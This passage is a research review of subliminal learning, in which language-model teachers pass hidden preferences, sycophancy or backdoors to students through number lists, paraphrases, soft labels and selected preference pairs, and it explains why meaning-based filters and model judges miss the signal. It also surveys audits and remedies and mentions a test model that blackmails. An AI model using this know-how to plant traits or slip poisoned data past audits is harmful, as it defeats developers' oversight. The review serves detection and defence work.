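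### Changing one difference at a time

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues published experiments that separate the ways a teacher and student can differ, using models small enough that many pretraining runs exist. Some of their Pythia-160M models had the same random starting weights but were trained on the pretraining data in a different order. Others had different starting weights and the same order, or differed in both. Each OLMo-1B model was pretrained on one of three text collections, with two sets of starting weights for each collection. They also paired Pythia-160M with the larger Pythia-410M, and with OLMo-1B, which has a different architecture.

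The public PolyPythias release includes three models that supposedly share Pythia-160M's data order but have their own starting weights. When Tang and colleagues inspected the saved checkpoints, the weights differed from Pythia-160M's at step 0 but were identical at step 1, so something had apparently overwritten them. A few rows of a model's input table belong to no real token, and training shrinks these rows without changing their direction. In the finished models, these rows still pointed the same way as Pythia-160M's at step 1, with a cosine above 0.999999997, which confirmed the overwriting. Anyone who relied on the release's labels would have mistaken transfer between models with the same starting weights for transfer between models with different ones.

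Tang and colleagues therefore pretrained two models with new starting weights, and a fresh copy of Pythia-160M to compare them with. The copy had the same starting weights, data order and nominal training recipe as the original, but ran on different hardware, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding errors. These errors can build up over 143,000 training steps. Transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as transfer between models trained with different data orders. So the large advantage in subliminal learning comes from sharing the finished checkpoint, not just the starting weights and training recipe.

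### Students that beat every control

For each pair of base models, Tang and colleagues usually fine-tuned ten teachers with different settings, and trained students on each teacher's number lists using at least 30 combinations of learning rate and other training settings. For every combination, they also trained one control student on numbers generated by the teacher's base model.

Most settings might transfer nothing between different models, and an average over all of them could hide a few that do. The measure is therefore the number of students that give the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control does for the same animal and pair of base models.

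Some students would pass this test by luck. If 300 students and 30 controls all behaved alike, we would expect about 300/31, or roughly ten, of the students to beat the best control. A permutation test estimates how many students would pass by luck. At each combination of settings, it pools the control with the students, labels one of them the control at random, and repeats the count. Tang and colleagues did this 20,000 times for each kind of pair. For Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students beat every control, while random labels gave more than 586 only 5% of the time. No random relabelling reached the real count for any of the ten kinds of pair.

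| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
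| Same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Across sizes and architectures** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The test shows that transfer occurs in every row, but not that it is usually noticeable. The medians include only the students that beat every control. When both starting weights and data order differed in Pythia, 81% of students failed to beat every control, so the typical student gained even less than 0.8 points.

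The Pythia rows also combine results for four animals, and the preference for dogs transferred much more strongly than the preferences for cats, lions or pigs. Among students of dog-preferring teachers, those that beat every control had a median gain of 49.0 points with a shared model and 5.6 points with different weights and data order. Pythia-160M originally gives "dog" a probability of about 1% on these prompts, so a gain of 5.6 points is proportionally large. The weakest result, for the preference for lions between models that shared only their data order, narrowly missed statistical significance when taken alone.

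Sharing starting weights helped in Pythia. For dogs, it added about seven or eight points on average, whereas sharing the data order had no detectable benefit. In OLMo, sharing starting weights had no detectable benefit. The Pythia models with shared starting weights were all trained on the same text, but those in OLMo were trained on different text. That may have erased much of what the OLMo models had in common, which would explain the different results.

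Another possible explanation for the transfer between different models is that lists from any fine-tuned teacher make a student favour animals in general, perhaps because the teachers' replies were much shorter than the controls' data. To check this, Tang and colleagues looked at nine other animals in two cases where the transfer was large enough to measure. The probability of "dog" had risen by 3 to 4 points and that of every other animal by at most 0.1, so the increase was specific to the teacher's animal. But "dog" was already one of the two most likely animals in these models, so lists from a teacher with a different favourite would make a stronger control.

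### What long training does to the comparison

The Pythia students trained for up to 20 passes over 10,000 lists. When teacher and student shared a base model, average transfer peaked after 3 to 10 passes, then fell slightly in some models and almost disappeared in one. When their base models differed, average transfer was still rising when training ended. Comparing the two only after the last pass can therefore understate the advantage of sharing a base model.

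Long training also damages the student. In a separate set of runs with a shared base model, Tang and colleagues trained students for 20 passes at the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer. The loss on ordinary text rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats per token, so the typical probability the student gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of 3 to 55. Developers would be unlikely to keep a model this damaged. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after similarly long training, so transfer may be weaker in practice.

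However, transfer doesn't depend on this damage. Tang and colleagues found statistically detectable transfer after much shorter training, and training barely affected OLMo's language ability. The OLMo medians of two to three points are therefore a better guide to what a working model might pick up from a different model, at least for a simple preference.

They also held each teacher's lists fixed and changed only the student's base model. In 70 of 72 comparisons in Pythia, and all 15 in OLMo, the student that shared its teacher's base model stayed ahead throughout training. Both exceptions involved the same teacher. The students that shared its base model lost most of the preference after an early peak, and students with two other base models overtook them between the tenth and twentieth pass.

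### Why soft labels cross more easily

The advantage of sharing a base model disappeared when Tang and colleagues used soft labels. They again fine-tuned teachers on documents about the popularity of bears, and these teachers supplied probabilities for text that the students wrote. A typical document mentions bears only in passing. For example, one describes a town festival where children carry bear-shaped lanterns. The control students had teachers fine-tuned on similar documents that don't mention animals.

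Across ten Pythia-160M models, every student had a stronger preference than its control, whether or not it shared starting weights or data order with its teacher. Tang and colleagues then tried pairs that differed in size or family, using Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, an OLMo model trained by AMD, and small models from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, by an average of at least two percentage points in each. In the other four, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher had at least a billion parameters. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student acquired more of the preference from a different model than from a teacher built on its own base model. In five of those 13, the more effective teacher had the weaker preference.

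The transfer is probably mostly ordinary dark knowledge, because the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear", which means the same to every model in the experiment. Almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M when the loss excluded the animal names. The 26 successful pairs are therefore weak evidence that non-semantic signals cross between models. They matter more to developers who distil one model into another with soft labels, because choosing a teacher from a different family does not protect against the transfer.

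### Good senders and good receivers

A trait can pass well from one model to another but poorly in the opposite direction. With soft labels, Pythia-160M passed its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters about as well as to its own copies, but it acquired little from any of them. With number lists, a retrained version of Pythia-160M, which differed from the original mainly in its learning-rate schedule, passed a preference for dogs strongly to two closely related models but acquired little from either. Among the OLMo models, the one trained on the web collection C4 passed its preference effectively to both of the others, and the one trained on the Dolma collection acquired the preference effectively from both of the others. These differences between sending and receiving depend partly on the trait, and were much smaller for cats, lions and pigs than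 for dogs.

The simple linear theory does not predict this asymmetry. In that theory, the change in the student's trait is proportional to the product of the two models' couplings, $k_S k_T$, which stays the same when the models swap roles. The asymmetry must therefore come from something the formula leaves out. The formula does not account for the thousands of steps real students take, for their training on lists the teacher wrote, or for the possibility that two teachers may need changes of very different size to acquire the same preference.

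Tang and colleagues studied how the two roles arise during pretraining by making teachers and students from checkpoints saved at different points in the same run. In Pythia-160M and its variants, transfer through numbers between a teacher and student made from the same checkpoint stayed weak for much of pretraining, then rose sharply. The timing of the rise varied between runs. Teachers made from early checkpoints already showed the preference almost perfectly, so weak teachers did not cause the weak early transfer.

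They then combined 13 checkpoints in every possible way as teacher and student. The checkpoint from step 85,000 turned out to be a much better teacher than student. Later checkpoints acquired a stronger preference from its numbers than it did itself, and it learned little from any teacher. A simple formula described these grids well. If $M_{ts}$ is the transfer from teacher checkpoint $t$ to student checkpoint $s$, then

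$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\,b_s + c\,e^{-|t-s|/L}.$$

Here $a_t$ is how well the teacher passes on a trait, $b_s$ is how well the student picks it up, and the last term is a bonus for checkpoints close together in pretraining. Across thirteen Pythia grids, the formula explained 90–97% of the variation in teacher–student pairs left out of the fit. The product $a_t b_s$ alone also did well, so closeness made only a modest difference. A rival formula, in which transfer depends only on the less mature checkpoint, fitted less well in nearly every grid, and it cannot account for transfer that changes when teacher and student swap roles. The full formula also fitted well in three of four OLMo runs, but much less well in the other.

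With soft labels, models became able to pass on a preference before they became able to acquire one. Teachers made from the step-2,000 checkpoint passed the bear preference to students from later checkpoints in all 33 grids that Tang and colleagues tested. Teachers from later checkpoints had stronger preferences but transmitted almost nothing to students from step 2,000. The ability to acquire the preference appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

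A model that can't pass a trait to its own copies might therefore still pass it to a different model. When transfer between two models fails, the teacher may be bad at passing on the trait or the student bad at picking it up, even if the two are compatible. It's unclear how far this applies to the failure between GPT-4.1 and Qwen, because the formula describes checkpoints from a single run, which share their starting weights and much of their training. Nobody has fitted it to models from different companies.

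### Ordinary answers and faint meaning

Transfer between model families is stronger when the teacher writes ordinary prose. In 2026, Draganov and colleagues described one version, which they called phantom transfer. According to Feng and colleagues, Draganov's team prompted a teacher to love an entity such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism and had it answer everyday instructions. They then used rules and a language model judge to remove every answer that referred to the entity. The judge was told which entity to look for and to flag even subtle signs of the preference. Students from other model families still acquired the preference.

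If the filtered answers really had no meaning connected to the entity, phantom transfer would refute the claim that non-semantic signals pass only between models that share a base. Critics doubt that the filters removed all such meaning. For example, a filter looking for praise of Britain may remove "London" but keep rain and "fish and chips". *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) questions whether the result is sound, citing work by Blank and Bhatia, who helped write the steering-vector paper. In a forum post, Casademunt and colleagues conclude that phantom transfer works through extremely subtle semantic cues. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the filtered data, and say that their own results support the semantic explanation.

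Their reply is convincing for phantom transfer. A judge that reads one answer at a time may find nothing suspicious in a single mention of rain, but ten thousand answers that mention rain, tea and queues slightly too often will push any model trained on human text towards Britain. Each cue can be weak as long as both models associate it with the same thing.

Conmy's experiments show how hard it is to be sure that no such cues remain. They used teachers and students from different families to rule out most subliminal learning. In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B, which tends to sound despondent when told repeatedly that it is wrong, answered 20,000 varied prompts. Conmy removed every exchange in which a judge detected even slight negative emotion, and trained a base model from the Qwen family on the rest. The student still expressed more negative emotion than one trained on answers from Llama.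 Conmy suspected that the student had learned to identify as Gemma and was imitating Gemma's behavior, but removing all answers that mentioned Gemma or Google did not change how much negative emotion it expressed.

Another of Conmy's teachers was a Qwen model that often denied documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. A small Llama model trained on the teacher's answers to general prompts denied about 35% of such facts, compared with 1% before training. A classifier found only four of the 20,000 prompts to be about sensitive Chinese topics, and Conmy had removed those. Conmy says early follow-up work points to more general political content as a possible cause. If that is right, the filter was too narrow, and the result doesn't show transfer through text unrelated to the trait, as it first seemed to.

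These traits do not always pass between model families either. Gemma 4 31B blackmails almost every time in a well-known test scenario. Training on its data raised an Nvidia model's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%, but had practically no effect on the Qwen base model.

Part of the dispute is about words. In a comment on the forum post *Subliminal learning across models*, one reader proposes calling such cases "subtle generalization" and keeping "subliminal learning" for effects that do not cross between models. The distinction between semantic and non-semantic signals is useful, but this definition would settle in advance whether number lists can cause subliminal learning across models. It would exclude the transfer that Tang and colleagues found between unrelated Pythia models, even though the data contained only numbers.

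### Preference pairs that act like a prompt

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, transfer traits without having a teacher write anything. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts from an existing preference dataset, in which each prompt $p$ has a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected response $r^-$. A teacher scores every pair by how much a system prompt $s$, such as "You really love owls", shifts it towards the preferred response:

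$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p,s)}{\pi(r^-\mid p,s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p)}{\pi(r^-\mid p)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the teacher assigns to a response. If the preferred response is twice as likely as the rejected one without the system prompt and three times as likely with it, then $w = \log 3 - \log 2 \approx 0.41$. The experimenter keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains a student on them with direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

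The explanation rests on much the same approximation as Liu and colleagues' theory of prompted teachers: the log-probability of a response is roughly $\psi(s)\cdot\phi(p,r)$, where the first vector depends on the system prompt and the second on the prompt and response. Let $v$ be the change in $\psi$ when the experimenter adds the system prompt, and let $d = \phi(p,r^+) - \phi(p,r^-)$. The score then becomes

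$$w \approx v\cdot d.$$

The student trains without the system prompt. To make the preferred response more likely, it can move its own $\psi$ a little way along $d$. After many pairs, it has moved by $\sum_i c_i d_i$ with positive step sizes $c_i$, and its movement in the direction of the system prompt is

$$v\cdot\sum_i c_i d_i \approx \sum_i c_i w_i.$$

Because the experimenter kept only pairs with positive scores, every term is positive. The student gradually shifts towards behaving as if it had the system prompt, even if no single pair reveals the prompt.

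A student with a different base model has its own $v$ and its own $d_i$, possibly of different lengths. This doesn't matter as long as the pairs that score highly for the teacher also have positive scores, on average, for the student. They probably will if the responses are ordinary prose, because a prompt that encourages flattery should make almost any capable model favour the more flattering of two responses, even if only slightly. The couplings behind number lists are accidental, so they don't produce this agreement between different base models.

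Hu and colleagues tested whether data selected by one model could pass a trait to other models. They gave OLMo-2-1B prompts for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and for misalignment, and used it to select pairs from a public preference dataset. They then trained five students on these pairs, four of which were models other than OLMo-2-1B. All five showed more of the chosen trait than before training, and more than students trained on randomly selected pairs.

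Selection therefore works across models, but we can't conclude from this that a non-semantic signal works across them too. The method doesn't limit how much meaning the selected pairs carry, and pairs chosen for sycophancy may well differ in ways a careful reader could notice.

### What might carry the remainder

Sharing a base model strongly favours transfer through number lists, but Tang and colleagues' experiments show that it is not strictly necessary. One possible explanation for the small effects between different models is that models trained on human text may all slightly associate certain numbers with dogs. In Long and Paulo's masking experiments, the numbers that favoured an animal varied from model to model, which is evidence against a strong shared association but does not rule out a weak one. Since part of the signal in Pythia lies in how often each number occurs, researchers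 could look for a weak association by checking whether dog teachers from unrelated base models favour the same numbers.

The accidental couplings between concepts in different models may also be less independent than they seem. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues studied polysemantic features, which are internal components that respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. They found that the same odd combinations of concepts recur across architectures and training methods. They did not study subliminal learning, but their finding suggests how a non-semantic signal could cross between models. If dogs and a certain number share a component in one model, they would be more likely than chance to share one in another, and the couplings in the two models would then agree in sign slightly more often than not.

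Similar vocabulary layers could have the same effect, as Brockers and colleagues proposed based on their digit classifiers. Tang and colleagues transferred preferences through numbers between models that all split text into tokens in the same or a similar way, and this may lead those models to develop similar vocabulary layers. Sampled numbers are plain text that any model can process, so researchers could repeat the experiment with models whose tokenizers have little in common. If the remaining transfer disappeared, similar vocabulary layers would become the leading explanation.

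## What content filters miss and what other checks can find

A content filter keeps or discards each training example according to its meaning. In subliminal learning, the teacher passes on a trait by writing some harmless continuations more often, and others less often, than its base model would. A single example doesn't show these differences in frequency, so a filter that examines one example at a time can't detect them.

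### Ten thousand innocent lists

Suppose an ordinary model starts 10% of its number lists with a 7, and a prompt about owls raises this to 12% but changes nothing else about the lists. An inspector who knows both figures reads one list and tries to work out whether the owl teacher wrote it. The owl teacher is 0.12/0.10 = 1.2 times as likely as the ordinary model to start a list with a 7, and 0.88/0.90 ≈ 0.98 times as likely to start it with anything else. If the two sources were equally likely beforehand, the inspector's probability for the owl teacher rises from 50% to 54.5% if the list starts with a 7 and falls to 49.4% if it doesn't. Neither figure is a reason to discard the list.

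Over 10,000 lists, the ordinary model would start about 1,000 with a 7, give or take 30, while the owl teacher would start about 1,200. The inspector's evidence for the owl teacher, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, now averages

$$10{,}000\left[0.12\ln\frac{0.12}{0.10}+0.88\ln\frac{0.88}{0.90}\right]\approx 21,$$

which corresponds to odds of over a billion to one. To bring the 7s back to 10%, the inspector would have to delete about 220 of the 1,200 lists that start with one. Reading them could not reveal which 220, because any 220 would do.

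The inspector also needed to know the ordinary model's rate. Another company's model might start 12% of its lists with a 7 without any prompt, so the excess exists only relative to a particular model. Even an inspector who was certain of the excess could not infer owls from it, because the link between 7s and owls is specific to the weights of the model that generated the lists.

This argument applies to filters that look for meaning, but not to every test of the data. Anyone with the base model could generate fresh lists, count the 7s and find that the teacher's total is more than six standard deviations too high. But an auditor wouldn't know in advance which of many thousands of frequencies to compare. A test for any difference would also flag harmless changes, since a prompt that asks for brevity probably shifts the digits too. A useful audit therefore has to determine how the difference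 would affect a student.

### Format rules, word lists and model judges

In number experiments, the format rule removes most of the replies that are filtered out. Cloud and colleagues' rule removed 23–38% of their number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), but it selects for layout, and the surviving lists still follow the teacher's probabilities. Some experimenters add a word list. The filter in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) also screens for the trait's name and close variants of it, and the experimenters sample until they have the planned number of accepted replies. A word list catches nothing more when the format rule already limits replies to numbers.

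Model judges did no better. Hadley and Gultepe recount that Cloud and colleagues asked other models to examine the data, and also put hundreds or thousands of examples in the student model's prompt. Neither method identified the trait. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to propose system prompts that might have produced the lists, and showed it examples along with scores for how well its earlier proposals fitted the data. In 20 runs, it never named the animal and instead produced generic instructions, such as to act as a strict solver of number puzzles.

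A model can't pick up from its prompt what it would learn from training on the same lists, and one of Hadley and Gultepe's measurements suggests why. They compared the base model's average activations on 512 lists from a steered teacher with those on 512 ordinary lists, and the difference was unrelated to the teacher's steering vector. So reading the lists didn't noticeably activate the model's representation of the animal. The trait shows up only in how the weights or activations would have to change for the model to predict the lists better.

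### Faithful paraphrases

Number lists are an easy case for the argument because they contain so little to read. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested ordinary English in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Their teachers were copies of GPT-4.1 nano, prompted to love an animal and told to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and envelopes without changing the meaning. A second set consisted of attacks on dolphins or eagles, so a teacher prompted to love dolphins had to reword claims that dolphins are vicious.

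Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score every paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and discarded any that scored 0.95 or below. In the sets they checked most closely, this removed about 15% of the paraphrases of unrelated sentences and up to 61% of the paraphrases of hostile ones. For the unrelated sentences, they then used a word list to filter out the animal and words associated with it. The dolphin list included "ocean", "swim" and "sonar", and the eagle list included words as general as "sharp" and "height". A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rejected only 1–2% of what the first had accepted.

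Gisler and colleagues then trained each GPT-4.1 nano student on 10,000 paraphrases and compared these students with control students trained on an unprompted teacher's paraphrases.

| Teacher's favourite | Gain from unrelated sentences (percentage points) | Gain from sentences hostile to the animal (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
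| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tested |

Student models learned to prefer dolphins about as well from insults that mentioned dolphins as from sentences about envelopes. Control students barely changed when they trained on the same insults worded by an unprompted teacher, so frequent mention of dolphins can't explain the effect.

A search for telltale words found some that the eagle teacher used more often than the unprompted teacher. "Decide" appeared 29 times in the eagle teacher's paraphrases and once in the unprompted teacher's, and "countless" appeared 24 times and once. These counts come from repeated paraphrases of the same sentences, so the differences are less surprising than they look, and Gisler and colleagues did not test them statistically. Like the extra 7s in the example, the differences are easy to count, but a reader would not connect "decide" with eagles.

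The experiment doesn't settle whether the signal was free of meaning. Both judges assessed fidelity, and neither had to guess the teacher's favourite animal. A teacher could choose slightly livelier or more watery words in thousands of faithful paraphrases. The untrained model also already answered "dolphin" about 32% of the time, so training that made it more enthusiastic in general might have strengthened that answer. This objection applies less to the eagle result, since eagles started at 14%. Testing students from a different base model would help to distinguish a meaningful signal from accidental patterns, as it did for phantom transfer, but Gisler and colleagues tested only one model. Blank and colleagues reproduced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B for tigers, with a stricter filter than the one they used for numbers.

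These results seem to conflict with reports that paraphrasing destroys the signal. Hadley and Gultepe cite Schrodi and colleagues for that claim and compare the effect to the damage from shuffling number lists. But according to Gisler and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues paraphrased the request that the student saw, and transfer weakened because this request no longer matched the one the teacher had answered. Gisler and colleagues kept the request the same and had the biased teacher do the paraphrasing.

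When a teacher rewrites a sentence, it samples the new words from its altered probabilities, so rewriting adds signal. An unrelated model that sees only the teacher's text can only lose information about the teacher when it rewrites that text. A developer could therefore have a clean, unrelated model rewrite suspect prose, which should remove much of any signal carried by wording. Signal carried by meaning would remain, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning, and the student might pick up traits of the rewriting model instead.

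### Audits that use the model

Because the signal exists only relative to a model, researchers have built audits that use the model's loss, gradients and weights. These audits differ in what the auditor needs and when they can be run.

| Check | What the auditor needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a prompt that explains the data (Hu and colleagues) | Training data and base-model weights, before training | Named the animal in 18 of 20 runs with prompted teachers; much less reliable with steered ones | On randomly chosen preference pairs, scores almost always near zero |
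| Match gradients to known trait directions (Hadley and Gultepe) | Data, base-model weights and a list of candidate traits, before training | Visible match for steered teachers, none for prompted ones | No rate reported |
| Read the trait from the weight update (Amjith and colleagues) | The student's LoRA update and base-model weights, after training | Trait ranked first of 12,688 words for 24 of 30 students, and in the top ten for all 30 | None among 10 control students, at a threshold that caught 90% of students with a trait |
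| Compare the student's first update with the teacher's weight change (Madl) | Data, starting weights and the teacher's weights, before training | AUC of 0.997 in digit classifiers | No valid threshold for language models |

The AUC in the last row is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

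#### Recovering the teacher's prompt

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that best helps the base model predict the lists. According to their proof, this should be the teacher's own system prompt. SALVE starts with a soft prompt, a series of 128 artificial token vectors that need not correspond to any words. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors until the frozen model predicts the lists as well as it can. SALVE then replaces the system prompt with the soft prompt and asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words.

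The model often replies with something generic, such as a line about being a helpful assistant. SALVE therefore builds the reply one sentence at a time. It samples many possible next sentences, tests each partial prompt on 256 training examples, and keeps the four that best help the model predict those examples. From one set of cat lists, it recovered a description of an assistant "with a profound love for cats". When Hu and colleagues gave the untrained model these recovered prompts, it named the teacher's animal in 88% of answers, compared with 98% with the original prompts and 5% with the default prompt.

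Search methods without the step that puts the soft prompt into words never named the animal. Several found strings that improved the model's predictions, but the strings were gibberish. Someone who audits data by optimization can therefore find a prompt that captures part of the signal but doesn't explain it.

SALVE also named the animal in lists that had little effect on Llama students. Hu and colleagues suspected that the usual LoRA training was bad at learning what the prompt did. They tried adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt in training and testing, and separately tried training only the table of vectors that represents the input tokens. With either change, the same lists transferred the preference. A trial run in which a student acquires no trait therefore doesn't show that a dataset is safe, because a different training method might transfer one.

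Real training data is a mixture, so Hu and colleagues replaced part of each dataset with unbiased numbers. In these mixtures, the recovered prompts began to name the animal at about the same concentration of biased numbers at which students began to prefer it, so the method can detect roughly the amount of biased data needed to pass on the preference.

The prompt search is weaker when no short prompt describes what the teacher did. With steered teachers, the search evaluated a prompt that named the animal in about a third of all runs but returned another that fitted the data better. Hu and colleagues also tested the search on preference pairs selected to convey sycophancy or misalignment. One model predicted behaviour from each recovered prompt, and another checked the predictions. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced a revealing prompt, but individual runs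 could miss the trait entirely. Some prompts also contained invented details, and one recovered from the sycophancy data digressed into being judgmental about carbohydrates. An auditor who didn't already know the trait would have to run the search several times and look for what the prompts have in common.

#### Gradients and candidate traits

Hadley and Gultepe tried a check that needs less compute. They ran the base model on a steered teacher's lists, averaged the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's activations, and compared the result with steering vectors for a set of animals. In Gemma, each dataset's gradient clearly tended to match its own animal's vector. The pattern was weaker in Llama, and for prompted teachers the check did not identify the animal in either model.

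Even for steered teachers, the check works only if the auditor already has the right vector. Hadley and Gultepe write that they would probably have missed the trait without it, because the words closest to the gradient had no visible connection to the animal.

The failure with prompted teachers may be partly due to the choice of vector, since Blank and colleagues found a slight match with a vector taken from the cat prompt itself. An auditor could compute such vectors for a long list of suspected prompts, but nobody has reported how often this would catch a trait or raise a false alarm.

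#### Reading the weight update

Amjith and colleagues' method, the weight lens, inspects the finished student and doesn't need its training data. For each candidate word $w$, it takes a unit vector $\hat\tau_w$ that represents the word in the base model, relative to the other candidates. It then measures how much of the student's weight update writes in that direction:

$$s(w)=\sum_m \lVert \hat\tau_w^\top \Delta W_m\rVert^2.$$

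The sum runs over the matrices $m$ whose output goes into the residual stream, and $\Delta W_m$ is the LoRA correction to each. A student that has learned to push its activations toward "cat" on many inputs should have a high score for that word.

The lens ranked the trait first for 24 of the 30 students. For the other six, it ranked a closely related word first ("kitten" for the five cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student), so the errors would hardly mislead anyone. It also revealed colours that never showed up in the images from Amjith and colleagues' earlier experiment. Asking the students was much less effective. When Amjith and colleagues ranked 30 possible answers by how much their log-probability had risen since training, the trait came first for only five of the 30 students, because related answers such as "hawk" for eagle students often rose more.

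The lens ranks some word first for every model, even one without a trait, so a detection test also needs control students to show which scores are unusually high. Compared with controls, the AUC was 1.000 over English words. However, Amjith and colleagues had only ten controls. With zero false alarms out of ten, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%, which would be too high for routine use. The method still worked fairly well at LoRA rank 256, where the trait was among the top ten English words for 10 of 12 students. The main experiments all used one base model and teachers whose trait has a name. A tendency to sabotage one company's code might have no single word for the lens to find.

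#### Why no one audit suffices

According to Madl, which of these checks could work in principle depends on which part of the model carries the trait. In the digit classifiers, where the student's hidden layers carry it, comparing the student's first update with the teacher's weight change works as a test before training. Madl's advance predictions for five new kinds of noise were off by about six percentage points of accuracy on average.

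The same test is unreliable for a language model's preference for a single token. Madl gave teachers such preferences and removed the favoured token from the soft-label loss. When that token named a commercial organization, the students' probability for it still rose about 2,500-fold, to 40% on average. Entangled tokens, which are the missing token's neighbours in the output layer (such as "eight" and "nine" for "seven"), carried the preference. In one run, removing the 100 nearest tokens as well cut the student's probability for the missing token from 0.49 to 0.03, while removing 100 random tokens of similar frequency changed nothing. Deleting a forbidden name therefore gives little protection, although this is a milder case of subliminal learning than number lists because some of the neighbours are related in meaning, such as "eagle" for "owl".

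An auditor can catch this kind of preference after training by looking for tokens whose probability has risen unusually compared with the base model. Madl's tool, distill-lint, needs only the student and its base, and uses clean students to control the rate of false alarms. It can also repair the model by changing the favoured token's output vector so that it no longer overlaps with its neighbours' vectors. This reduced the preference from about 0.5 to below 0.001, with no measurable harm to ordinary text.

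None of these checks worked for sycophancy. When Madl excluded words that mark agreement or correction when computing the loss, students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree with false claims. Four audits missed this tendency in two model families. Learning to agree with users doesn't make any particular token more likely in general, so a token scan that finds nothing is not evidence that the behaviour is absent. The best detection rates so far are for favourite animals and colours, but the traits that matter most for safety are probably more like sycophancy.

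### Remedies

If the signal is specific to one base model, a simple precaution is to use a teacher built on a different one. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studies small models with deliberately planted quirks, used different base models for teachers and students for this reason. The precaution greatly weakens transfer through number lists. However, van der Weijden and colleagues, like most experimenters, start teacher and student from the same model because the effect is strongest there, and many developers also use the same model for both when a model generates its own training data. The precaution also offers little protection when the signal has meaning, as in phantom transfer, or when the student sees soft labels that include the trait's name.

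Liminal training changes how the student is trained but keeps the shared base model. Yanagisawa and colleagues proposed it in 2025 after observing that students acquire the trait quickly during an early period of training. A penalty keeps the student's token probabilities close to the base model's during that period, then fades to zero by the end of training. Kitkana and Arora report that this suppressed traits in small language models.

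Kitkana and Arora then tried the penalty on the digit classifier, applying it in full for the first of five passes and reducing it steadily over the other four. Students reached 49.0% accuracy on average, compared with 55.3% without the penalty. Over 100 seeds, that difference is too large to be chance, but the students still kept about 86% of the accuracy above guessing that they would have gained without the penalty. They learned more slowly at first, then narrowed the gap as the penalty faded.

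The linear theory predicts this outcome. In the two-weight model, the student's endpoint depends on which outputs it must match. A temporary penalty holds it partway there, and when the penalty is removed, the remaining error pushes it along the same path. The trait stays away only if something has changed by then, such as the student having found another way to fit its data. That may happen in language models, which can memorize their training lists, but nobody has shown that it explains Yanagisawa and colleagues' result. A permanent penalty isn't clearly better either, since Feng and colleagues found that several common forms of regularization strengthen transfer.

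Removing the part of each gradient that points toward the trait stopped transfer in the digit experiment. But this requires a loss that measures the trait, and a developer who already knows what to measure could test the student for it directly. Madl's repair of the output layer similarly requires the developer to know what to repair, though the token scan may reveal this first.

Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data came from and testing the teacher, the model that produced it. Testing the teacher has a clear advantage over testing the data or the student, because the teacher usually shows the trait far more strongly. In Dubiński and colleagues' backdoor experiment, the teacher answered in French after female names about four times as often as its students did. But the evaluator still has to ask the right question, and one who never included a name would have seen nothing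 wrong with this teacher.

### When harmless data meets other data

Diluting suspect data with clean data weakened the trait in Hu and colleagues' mixtures, but it can also strengthen the data's effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some data with little effect on its own produced a hidden backdoor once they mixed it with clean data of a similar kind. They observed this both in subliminal learning and in settings without a teacher, including an image classifier.

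Their explanation is the contrast between suspect and clean examples. If every suspect example shares a distinctive feature, training a student only on those examples gives it no evidence of whether the trait goes with that feature or with the task as a whole. Clean examples of the same task lack both the feature and the trait, so adding them trains the student to connect the two. Hu and colleagues' lists had no such feature, which may be why dilution only weakened their effect.

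This is a problem for any audit that examines one dataset at a time, even if it uses the right model. A developer could train a test student on a supplier's data, find no change, and then create the backdoor by adding its own clean data. Clarke and colleagues describe this as a possible limitation of auditing or filtering data in isolation. An auditor would have to test the mixture the developer intends to use, and retest whenever it changes.

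### Evidence from real training runs

Nearly everything known about subliminal learning comes from datasets that researchers built to produce it. The titles and summaries on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* up to July 2026 include the original subliminal learning experiments and many studies of models with deliberately implanted behaviour, but no case of subliminal learning in the training of a released model. Short summaries could easily omit such a case, and a laboratory might instead describe one in the documentation for a particular model.

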